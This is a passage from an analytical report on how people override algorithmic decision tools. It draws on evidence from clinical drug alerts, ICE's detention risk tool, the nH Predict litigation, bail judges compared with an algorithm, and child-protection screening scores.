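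That second range is too wide to support a general verdict on doctors. An older review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), suggests that whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert. Across 23 studies, panels considered 63 to 100 percent of allergy alert overrides appropriate, compared with 0 to 95 percent of interaction alert overrides. Panels often accepted an override if the doctor had given a reason such as "will monitor", which doesn't establish that anyone monitored the patient.

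In one outpatient study in that review, doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 60 percent of interaction alerts. Of these overrides, 92 percent were appropriate for allergy alerts, compared with only 12 percent for interaction alerts. So although doctors overrode allergy alerts more often, they wrongly dismissed only about 6 percent of them, compared with about 53 percent of interaction alerts.

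### How many justified alerts doctors lose

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed medical records from an emergency department in Seoul to find out what happens to the few alerts that matter. Alerts there appeared as text beside the prescription, and doctors could continue without responding. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3 percent) clinically appropriate. Doctors failed to follow 15 of those 28.

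The panel judged that doctors responded appropriately to 92.4 percent of the alerts. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately to 92.7 percent, but would have missed all 28 justified warnings. When most alerts are wrong, most overrides can be correct even if doctors pay no attention to the alerts.

With 354 unjustified alerts and 28 justified ones, ignoring every alert is better than obeying every alert only if missing a justified one is less than about 13 times as bad as obeying an unjustified one. A doctor might accept missing a justified alert about a slightly high dose of a mild drug, but hardly one about a lethal dose. One clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* drew a similar distinction: "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

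Doctors at a hospital in Seoul told justified alerts from unjustified ones fairly well, but still overrode more than half of the justified ones. Many who deleted a prescription after an alert entered it again within 48 hours, which Park and colleagues counted as an override. On that count, doctors followed 13 of the 28 justified alerts and at most 14 of the 354 unjustified ones. The hospital's computer log didn't count these re-entries as overrides, so doctors seemed to follow alerts almost at random. In the log, 7 percent of overridden alerts were justified, compared with 7.7 percent of the others.

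These figures are rough. Park and colleagues sampled only 20 alert types that doctors often overrode, so the share of justified alerts was probably higher across the whole system. The panel members agreed only moderately about which alerts were appropriate (kappa 0.47), and less about doctors' responses (0.28).

It's hard to know how much harm the lost alerts cause. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients in total, that compared care with and without interaction alerts. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14 percent lower with alerts, but the uncertainty ranged from a 44 percent reduction to a 34 percent increase, so a large benefit is possible but hasn't been demonstrated.

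### Cutting and grading alerts

Removing useless alerts almost always lowers the override rate, but a lower rate doesn't prove that people are paying more attention. Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode. The rate falls from 90 to 80 percent even if doctors treat the remaining alerts as before. To show that the cut improved attention, the hospital would have to find that doctors now follow more of the justified alerts among the 500 it kept.

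Doctors also override many alerts that remain after screening. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened drug interaction alerts to minimise the unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40 percent of the 24,849 alerts that remained. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most and considered 68 percent appropriate, so nearly a third were mistakes.

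Another option is to grade alerts by severity. One specialty hospital had three levels, and *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often each led to the interception of a prescription:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

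Reminders made up 42 percent of the alerts but just over 1 percent of the interceptions, so the hospital could have removed them with very little loss of the system's effect on prescribing. The gradient across alert levels doesn't show that labels alone changed doctors' minds, because the hospital reserved higher levels for more serious problems and a mandatory alert presumably leaves a doctor less choice.

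The same approach would suit the invented insurer. With 100 breaches in 10,000 claims, it could call the 575 most suspicious flags "priority" and the other 903 "reminders". About 14 percent of the priority flags would be right, compared with 1.3 percent of the reminders (12 of 903). A claim picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being a breach, so a reminder would give the reviewer almost no new information. If the insurer gives both groups the same label, reviewers will pay no more attention to the useful flags than to the rest.

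### Low accuracy or too many alerts

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers two problems with different remedies. A doctor may override an alert because she has learned that alerts like it are seldom right, in which case the hospital should make those alerts more accurate or remove them. Or she may be so overloaded that she dismisses even alerts she knows to be reliable. The hospital should then reduce the total number of alerts, including repeats of correct ones.

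Most studies don't collect the data needed to separate these explanations. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

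Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert, because similar rates would make fatigue a more likely explanation. In the outpatient study with the allergy and interaction alerts, override rates ranged from 24 to 85 percent across types, which counts against general fatigue. But doctors also dismissed many interaction alerts that deserved attention, which they wouldn't have done if they were judging the alerts accurately. They may have underestimated the danger, in which case explaining the severity of an interaction more clearly could help more than showing fewer alerts.

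They also propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. This is better than counting overrides, but it can't separate the two explanations by itself. A new doctor who expects most alerts to be right, and slowly learns that only 7 percent are, may also follow fewer justified alerts each month. She would be doing so because of what she had learned about the system, even if she never felt overloaded.

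*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), a study of 993 doctors at the Seoul hospital, found that overrides increased after the alert system had been running for about a year. The override rate averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts. This could be because those doctors grew more tired of the alerts or because they had more chances to learn that the alerts were poor. The researchers didn't assess whether the overrides were appropriate, and they relied on logs, which can miss prescriptions that doctors deleted and then entered again.

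The best direct test is Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. It covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Three findings bear on the question:

- For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept any given one.
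- For each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year, acceptance fell by 10 percent.
- Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits accepted about as many reminders as the others.

The first finding supports the idea that the number of reminders matters, although visits that trigger many reminders may also trigger less useful ones. The second fits both explanations, because a repeated reminder adds to the number of reminders and rarely contains new information. The third suggests that a busy schedule alone isn't the cause.

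Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance after launch. Some alerts do lose their effect over time. In an earlier study they cite, the response rate for an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Drug alerts in the New York clinics provided little evidence either way, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

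Doctors can remain attentive for years to an alert that applies to few patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted between 60 and 66 percent of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. They accepted 40 percent of alerts for patients previously prescribed this kind of drug and, by subtraction, about 96 percent for the rest. This difference shows that doctors were selective, since dismissing alerts unread out of fatigue wouldn't produce it.

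The 40-minute gauge experiment helps separate the effect of the number of alerts from the effect of their accuracy. Students with the perfect aid heard five times as many alerts as students with the miss-prone aid, but both groups' alerts were always right, and both groups responded almost equally fast (0.41 and 0.37 seconds). Responses slowed only in the group whose alerts were often wrong. That group also heard the most alerts, so the number may have contributed, and the experiment was too short to rule out fatigue over a working year.

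The evidence that people discount inaccurate alerts seems stronger than the evidence that volume alone makes them less responsive. An insurer could test both by giving some reviewers 20 flags a day and others 60, with 10 percent of flags correct for half of each group and 40 percent correct for the other half. It would then measure the share of correct flags that reviewers act on. If reviewers who receive 60 flags miss a larger share of the correct ones at the same accuracy, the insurer should limit the number of flags. If only accuracy matters, it should raise the cut-off for flagging and needn't worry about volume.

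Asking reviewers whether they feel fatigued would be a poor way to find out whether they disregard alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant who disregarded the hospital's alerts said "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". This person would report little fatigue on a survey but would probably miss the next justified alert.

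People can also keep overriding a model after its false alarms become less frequent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians overlook true alerts. Suppose the insurer raises its model's cut-off and the share of correct flags rises from 6 to 50 percent. A reviewer who still reads the flags will notice within a few weeks, but one who dismisses them unread won't find out on her own, so the insurer would have to tell her that the model has changed and show her some of the breaches it caught.

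## What happens when the organisation enforces the model's standard

If reviewers keep overriding a strict model, an insurer can make overriding harder instead of changing the model. The claims form might preselect "reject" whenever the model flags a claim, and a reviewer might have to write a reason or get a supervisor's consent to change it. Managers might also track how often each reviewer overrides the model. These measures may change which claims the insurer pays, even though its manual stays the same.

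Of the invented insurer's original 1,000 claims, the model flags 218 and the reviewers pay 93 of those, overriding 43 percent of its flags. If a manager then limits overrides to 10 percent of flags, the reviewers can override at most 21 and must reject at least 72 claims they would have paid. Even if they use all 21 overrides on sound claims, they will reject 60 more sound claims than before and catch 12 more breaches. As with the penalties for wrong overrides discussed earlier, the limit changes the reviewers' decisions but may not change their beliefs about the claims.

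The manager will see agreement between the model and the reviewers rise from 90.7 to 97.9 percent, and could easily conclude that the reviewers have come to trust the model. New reviewers will learn the job from these decisions, and the insurer may train the next model on them. After a few years the model's standard will be normal practice, although nobody decided that the old one was too lenient.

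### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport, and its officers decide whether to hold them while their cases proceed. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gave officers a computer tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, that rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the department meant the tool to curb detention by limiting it to people who posed either risk.

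The written rule is a federal regulation that lets an officer release someone who shows that he isn't dangerous and will probably attend his hearings. It was still in force when a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, quoted it in his *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020).

The tool originally had four possible outputs: detain, detain but allow release on bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), sworn evidence for people suing ICE, analysed 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office. The tool last recommended bond there on February 13, 2015, and last recommended release on June 5, 2017.

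The agency has been fairly open about why it made the second change. *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020) quotes a message telling field offices that all the tool's recommendations would "now be compliant" with President Trump's executive orders on immigration. The department confirmed to reporters that it had removed "release" to match one of those orders (Defense One, 2018).

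ICE changed the scores too. According to Belsher and colleagues, who represented the people suing, the tool had given 14 points to people who entered the country unlawfully after 2014, none to those who entered earlier and 1 to those with an unknown entry date. The revised version appears to have given all of them 14, and a total of 10 was enough for a "high risk" rating. Someone who had crossed the border in 1998 and lived quietly in New York ever since would have gone from no points for his entry to a high-risk rating.

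Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the agency-wide effect by comparing decisions shortly before and after June 5. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers became only slightly more likely to override it. When officers ordered a release, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

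A gradual drift in officers' attitudes shouldn't produce a sudden drop like this. But we can't attribute the drop to the missing recommendation alone, because ICE changed the scores at the same time and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The message to field offices may also have had its own effect, because officers learned from it what headquarters wanted.

### Whether the software changed decisions in New York

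In sworn evidence, Hausman attributes New York's rise in detention after June 2017 to the tool's new recommendations. His yearly figures make me doubt that the recommendations explain all of the rise. "Low risk" here means that the tool rated someone low for both flight and danger, and "detained" means held without the chance of bond.

| Year | Low-risk people the tool recommended releasing | Low-risk people detained | Everyone detained |
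|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 37% | 44% | 60% |
| 2014 | 71% | 35% | 60% |
| 2015 | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 2016 | 73% | 58% | 94% |
| 2017 | 61% | 85% | 97% |
| 2018 | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 2019 (to September) | 0% | 96% | 98% |

Most of the overall rise came in 2015, the year the bond recommendations ended. That fits the idea that recommendations matter, but the office also handled half as many cases in 2015 as in 2014, so it was probably dealing with different people.

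Officers had also begun to disregard release recommendations before the tool stopped making them. In early 2017 the tool recommended releasing 148 low-risk people. The office released or offered bond to only 36 low-risk people all year, so it must have detained at least 112 of the 148, or three-quarters. In 2014 the share was at most half. Officers may have been following a February 2017 memo in which the department told staff that the executive orders should inform detention decisions.

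After the change, the tool usually didn't recommend detention for low-risk people either. In 2018 it referred 144 of the 163 low-risk people to a supervisor without a recommendation and recommended detention for the other 19. ICE detained 158 of the 163, including at least 139 of the 144 referred to a supervisor. In those 139 cases, supervisors had no recommendation to defer to. The software may still have mattered, because an officer who wanted to release someone could no longer cite a recommendation to release, but in New York the software change looks like one part of a broader change in what managers expected.

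ICE denied that it had a policy of refusing release. Its deputy field director in New York told the court that officers considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved a criminal conviction or pending charge. An ICE spokesperson quoted by the ABA Journal said that officers always made the final decision. He added that the tool could still recommend bond, but in New York it had not done so in any of the 11,185 decisions after February 13, 2015.

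Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were clearly likely to prove that a no-release policy existed. He wrote that courts can infer a policy from what an agency does, and that an agency may change its policy only if it acknowledges the change and explains why. His injunction barred the New York office from using any practice stricter than those it had used before June 6, 2017.

The office responded by giving officers a worksheet to record their reasons. An ICE official testified that nothing else about the decisions had changed, that the office still used the revised tool, and that nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. Requiring reasons did little here, perhaps because officers had to write them for every decision and faced no consequences for bad ones. By contrast, an insurer that asks for reasons only when a reviewer pays a flagged claim gives her an incentive to reject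 it, because rejecting it saves her work.

The parties settled in 2022, but lawyers for the detainees later calculated that the office detained 99.8 percent of people between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Most of those 14 months fell under President Biden, so the practice continued after the administration that had rewritten the tool left office. A judge later ordered ICE to comply with the settlement and extended the monitoring by a day for each day of non-compliance, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* by The Bronx Defenders, who represent the detainees.

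### nH Predict and the length of nursing care

UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the US government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation facility.

A forecast of 15 days doesn't by itself end payment on day 15, but managers can turn it into a limit by how they judge their staff. If 15 days is the median stay for similar patients, half of them will need longer. Suppose a care coordinator has 20 patients, each with a forecast of 15 days, and her manager wants the total to stay within 2 percent of the forecast. The forecasts add up to 300 days, so her limit is 306. If the forecasts are right on average, and patients' real needs vary independently around them with a standard deviation of 5 days, the group will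 need more than 306 days about 39 percent of the time by chance alone. In those cases she has to miss her target or end someone's care early, even though neither the forecast nor the plan's written terms are at fault.

It has not been proven that anything like this happened at naviHealth. The families of two deceased patients sued in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements. The plaintiffs also allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions.

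The company says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it a guide to the help a patient may need, and said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The company doesn't seem to dispute that front-line staff use the tool, since UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) has a section on how care coordinators use it. Both positions are consistent with a coordinator using the forecast only to plan a patient's return home, but also with her feeling bound by it while a doctor formally signs each denial.

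Evidence about targets would therefore be especially valuable, but the court has not yet ruled on what staff had to do. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment. Such an order makes no finding about what the documents show.

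According to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken*, the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own coverage document. They will have to show that the company didn't do what it had promised, and showing that the tool was harsh or inaccurate wouldn't be enough by itself.

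The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence on whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone affected. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that by August 17 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against claims that members had overpaid for their insurance.

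### Ignoring the tool, working around it and complying

Enforcement seems to matter a great deal, because people who face none can ignore a tool altogether. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool. Its designers wanted judges to use it to find candidates for alternatives to prison, but judges routinely ignored it, and some didn't know their courts were supposed to use it. The state sentencing commission's early analysis found no effect.

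Distrust of algorithms was only a secondary reason judges didn't use the instrument. After years of public criticism, the commission had stopped it from showing them a risk score. Instead, it advised them to order more information, usually a report that could take 60 days, about defendants it rated low- or high-risk. In many counties the report contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, who might spend those weeks in jail. Even judges who generally favoured risk assessment dismissed this version. Pruss's interviews can't show how common each reason was across the state, but they show that ignoring an instrument can be sensible when its advice is useless.

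Staff who can't ignore a tool may change what they enter into it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States, most of them in Virginia. Officers there calculate a defendant's risk score and pass a recommendation to the judge. They can override the recommendation, but must justify this to the court in writing. Many told Riley that they also influenced the score itself, which needn't leave a record. One item, for instance, is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he counted informal work, whether or not the person paid tax on it, because he thought the item was really about how people spend their time.

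A claims reviewer could do the same for the customer who leaves hospital and files on day 34. If she enters the day he went home as the date of the loss, the claim is no longer late and the model recommends payment. The insurer records no override, so its managers may conclude that reviewers have accepted the 30-day limit, and the next model will be trained on a false date. A strict target for overrides makes this workaround more tempting.

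Workarounds can also correct a tool's mistakes. Pruss describes research on a child-neglect screening algorithm in Pennsylvania, where call screeners reduced the gap that the algorithm would have created between Black and white children. They did so by considering the whole case, including what the algorithm couldn't take into account.

It's harder to identify people who comply against their own judgment, because their decisions look the same as those of people who agree. Melissa Beebe, the nurse, could have been one of them, because she needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert. ICE's officers are a less convincing example. They almost never overrode recommendations to detain, but before June 2017 they overrode well over half of the recommendations to release. They had to type an explanation for either kind of override, so the extra effort can't account for the difference.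 Hausman suggests that officers who answer to supervisors lack the independence of judges. Many officers may also have preferred detention.

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, found evidence that ICE officers preferred stricter ratings from the agency's risk assessment tool, based on 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Under one early version of the tool, officers objected to about 33 percent of its low ratings for danger and just under 20 percent of its high ones. Under a later version, they objected to nearly 20 percent of the low ratings and under 2 percent of the high ones. Between the two versions, ICE repeatedly edited the tool, partly to reduce these objections.

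Officers therefore changed the tool's standard before using it changed their own. The agency had been moving the tool's advice closer to officers' judgments, so a manager who saw only the falling override rate might have overestimated how much officers were learning to accept that advice. The rate could also change without any edits to the tool. In the weeks around September 26, 2016, when the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, officers objected to 26 percent of ratings of low danger. Two days after the endorsement, they objected to 53 percent.

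### When enforcement restores the written rule

The case for enforcing a strict model is strongest when reviewers have drifted from a rule they had no authority to change. Suppose half the insurer's reviewers forgive late claims from hospital patients and half don't. Two customers who both file on day 34 then get different answers depending on who reviews the claim. The exception also isn't in the manual, so a customer who reads the limit there and assumes it is real may never file. Holding every reviewer to the model's reading would treat these customers alike. If the result seems too harsh, the insurer can write an exception into the manual, where everyone can see it.

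A tool can also hold reluctant staff to a more lenient standard. The Obama administration intended the original ICE tool to do this, because it expected officers to be more punitive than its policy. So it would be inconsistent to object to the 2017 change merely because managers used software to influence front-line decisions. Defenders of that change could also argue that the executive orders were public and came from an elected president, whereas officers who kept releasing people were following their own preferences.

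I find this defence only partly convincing. An agency can tighten its policy openly, but ICE never argued in court that a no-release policy would be lawful. It maintained that officers still considered each person individually, as the regulation envisaged. Meanwhile, the tool could no longer recommend release, which the regulation allowed. A model that never recommends release can't be applying a rule under which some people qualify for release, however accurate its scores are.

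Equal treatment isn't enough to show that enforcement has restored a rule. In 2014 the New York office detained 35 percent of low-risk people and 60 percent of people overall. By 2018 the figures were 97 and 99 percent. Decisions had become much more uniform, but they barely depended on risk, which was supposed to determine them. If an insurer enforces its manual properly, similar claims should get more similar decisions, and sound claims should still be decided differently from breaches.

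The blind panel described earlier would give the most direct evidence. If it sides with the model on disputed cases, the reviewers had drifted from the policy, and if it sides with the reviewers, enforcement is replacing the policy. Appeals are a rougher test. The people suing ICE alleged that immigration judges granted bond to about 40 percent of detainees after a full hearing, which suggests that many had qualified from the start. But those judges heard the cases weeks or months later and may have had better evidence.

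A record of changes to the model would also help. If the model became stricter without any change to the written policy, someone should be able to say which clause had been applied wrongly in the old version. For nH Predict, the dates on which coverage ended could indicate whether the forecast was working as a limit. Patients recover at different speeds, so if payments stopped on the forecast day far more often than doctors' notes would justify, it probably was. If the dates followed the notes instead, the company's account would look much more plausible.

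One model can both enforce the manual and go beyond it, as with the late claim and the lost receipt at the start of the report. A single target for overrides puts the same pressure on reviewers in both cases. The insurer could avoid this by requiring reviewers to seek consent for an override only when the model's recommendation rests on a clause in the manual.

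## Whether overrides make decisions better or worse

An insurer that makes its model harder to override is assuming that most overrides were mistakes. If the disagreements are about what the manual means, a blind panel can test that assumption. If they are about a prediction, such as whether a defendant will return to court, testing it requires knowing the outcome, and the decision itself often determines whether the outcome can be observed.

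### Selective labels

Researchers can see whether a released defendant fails to return to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned if released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Counting only the known mistakes therefore makes harsh overrides look better than lenient ones.

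Researchers can't safely estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar people. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 70 of them, and 14 of the 70 (20 percent) miss court or commit a crime. The court's records don't show why she detained the other 30. If her reasons had nothing to do with risk, about 20 percent of them would also have missed court or committed a crime. But if she detained them because of threats they had made, perhaps half would have, and the true rate for the whole group would be 29 percent.

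### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang avoided this problem. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining the roughly 16 percent of defendants with the highest scores for a new arrest. Judges overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of recommendations to release.

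Some of these overrides may only mean that a judge prefers to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did. To separate that preference from skill, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

difference = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released, if it had released the same share

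Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 17 percent of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again before their case ends. If she had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores, the misconduct rate would have been 14 percent, so the difference between her rate and the algorithm's is 3 percentage points. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does has a difference of zero, however lenient or strict she is.

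The original insurer example shows why the fixed rate matters. The reviewers and the model rank the claims in the same order, but the reviewers pay more of them. The model would pay 782 claims, of which 8 (1.0 percent) are breaches. The reviewers pay 875, of which 20 (2.3 percent) are breaches. The share of bad payments more than doubles because the reviewers pay more claims. If the model also had to pay 875, it would choose the same ones, including the 20 breaches.

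The court records contain each judge's misconduct rate but not the algorithm's, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained. To estimate it, the economists relied on the court's rota. About 60 judges covered the court in shifts, day and night, so for defendants who arrived in the same shift and period, chance largely decided which judge they got. This is quasi-random assignment, and it means that each judge saw a similar mix of people. The estimate then takes three steps:

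1. Choose a score cut-off and look only at defendants at or below it. For each judge, plot the share of them she released against the misconduct rate among those she released. Extend the line through these points to a release rate of 100 percent. The end of the line estimates the misconduct rate if judges had released the whole group.
2. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70 percent to 100 percent.
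3. Subtract the algorithm's rate at each judge's release rate from her own rate. Then estimate what share of judges truly did worse, allowing for chance in the individual figures.

To illustrate the first step with invented numbers, suppose three judges released 80, 85 and 90 percent of a group, and the misconduct rates among the people they released were 12, 13 and 14 percent. A line through these points rises 1 percentage point for every 5-point increase in the release rate, so it reaches 16 percent when everyone is released.

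Extending a line beyond the data is always risky, but here it doesn't extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The random assignment is also essential. Without it, the economists could only have calculated a range by assuming first the best and then the worst about everyone in detention, and that range would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

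### How well the judges' overrides worked

On average, misconduct rates among the people the judges released were 2.4 percentage points higher than they would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same rates. The economists estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

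| Who chooses the people to release | Misconduct rate among them |
|---|---|
| Judges, with the algorithm's advice | 15.9% |
| Chance | 14.7% |
| Algorithm alone, at the judges' release rates | about 13.5% |

The algorithm's lead over chance is only about 1 point, so a few bad overrides are enough for a judge to lose it.

The comparison with chance, however, oddly implies that judges detained some of the safest defendants. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7 percent, the rate among those detained would have been only about 9 percent if released. That may be true, but the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1 point, which grows to about 6 points for the detained group because so few people were detained. They could plausibly have been as risky as the people the judges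 released.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer than the finding about chance, with a standard error of 6 points compared with 14. When the economists extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best- and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, the share of judges who did worse was still at least 87 percent.

They also point out that releasing everyone would have produced a lower misconduct rate among those released than the judges achieved, but more cases of misconduct overall. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, which led to about 13 cases, and releasing all 100 would have led to about 15.

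### The judges who did better

Judges' results were fairly consistent over time, more so than luck alone would produce. The economists split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's earlier cases suggested a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later half was about 0.7 points above it, on average.

To find out what the best judges did differently, the economists put every judge with more than a 10 percent chance of having beaten the algorithm into a high-skill group. This threshold is low, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm. On average, though, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

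The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. They also didn't differ clearly in experience, politics, race or sex. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs, such as prior arrests, in nearly the same way. The economists trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and the predicted decisions for the two groups led to almost identical misconduct rates. The high-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions and the others did worse, which suggests that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

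The low-skill judges often gave this information the wrong weight. They were especially reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct much. They were also more willing than high-skill judges to release people whose reports included an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors did predict misconduct.

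The harsher decisions after an unrelated violent arrest, mentioned earlier, also came from low-skill judges. Over the four shifts after handling such a case, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often, while high-skill judges hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and less on demographic factors such as race.

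High-skill judges also set different release conditions, which makes their "skill" harder to interpret. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the other judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. The comparison assumes that these conditions don't affect whether a defendant commits misconduct. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage came from the conditions they set, and they may have been less exceptional at predicting whom to release.

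### Other cities and other aims

The results come from one city, where judges had unusually little chance to get information the algorithm lacked, unlike Adam Hart, the nurse in Henderson, who could look at his patient. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended.

The law in this city also gives bail judges the single aim of releasing most people while minimising misconduct. This makes it possible to measure their accuracy, but a judge who releases a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant's children have nobody else to look after them will count as less accurate. The same comparison would be hard to interpret in a sentencing court, where judges may legally pursue several aims.

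The economists looked for signs that other aims explained their results. At least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm within every subgroup of defendants the economists checked by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91 percent. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, and these tended to be the more accurate judges. Mercy towards parents would be hard to detect from the subgroup comparisons, because every subgroup includes parents.

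Every judge in the study saw the algorithm's advice. The results therefore suggest that the algorithm alone would have made better decisions than most of these judges made with its advice, but they don't show whether the advice improved the judges' decisions.

### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information than the bail judges did, and a technical fault revealed how they used it. Since August 2016, a tool had scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would enter foster care or that someone would report the family again. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

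Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When the correct foster-care score was 18 or more, staff investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

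Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake, although they would have investigated some of these mistakenly marked families without the tool.

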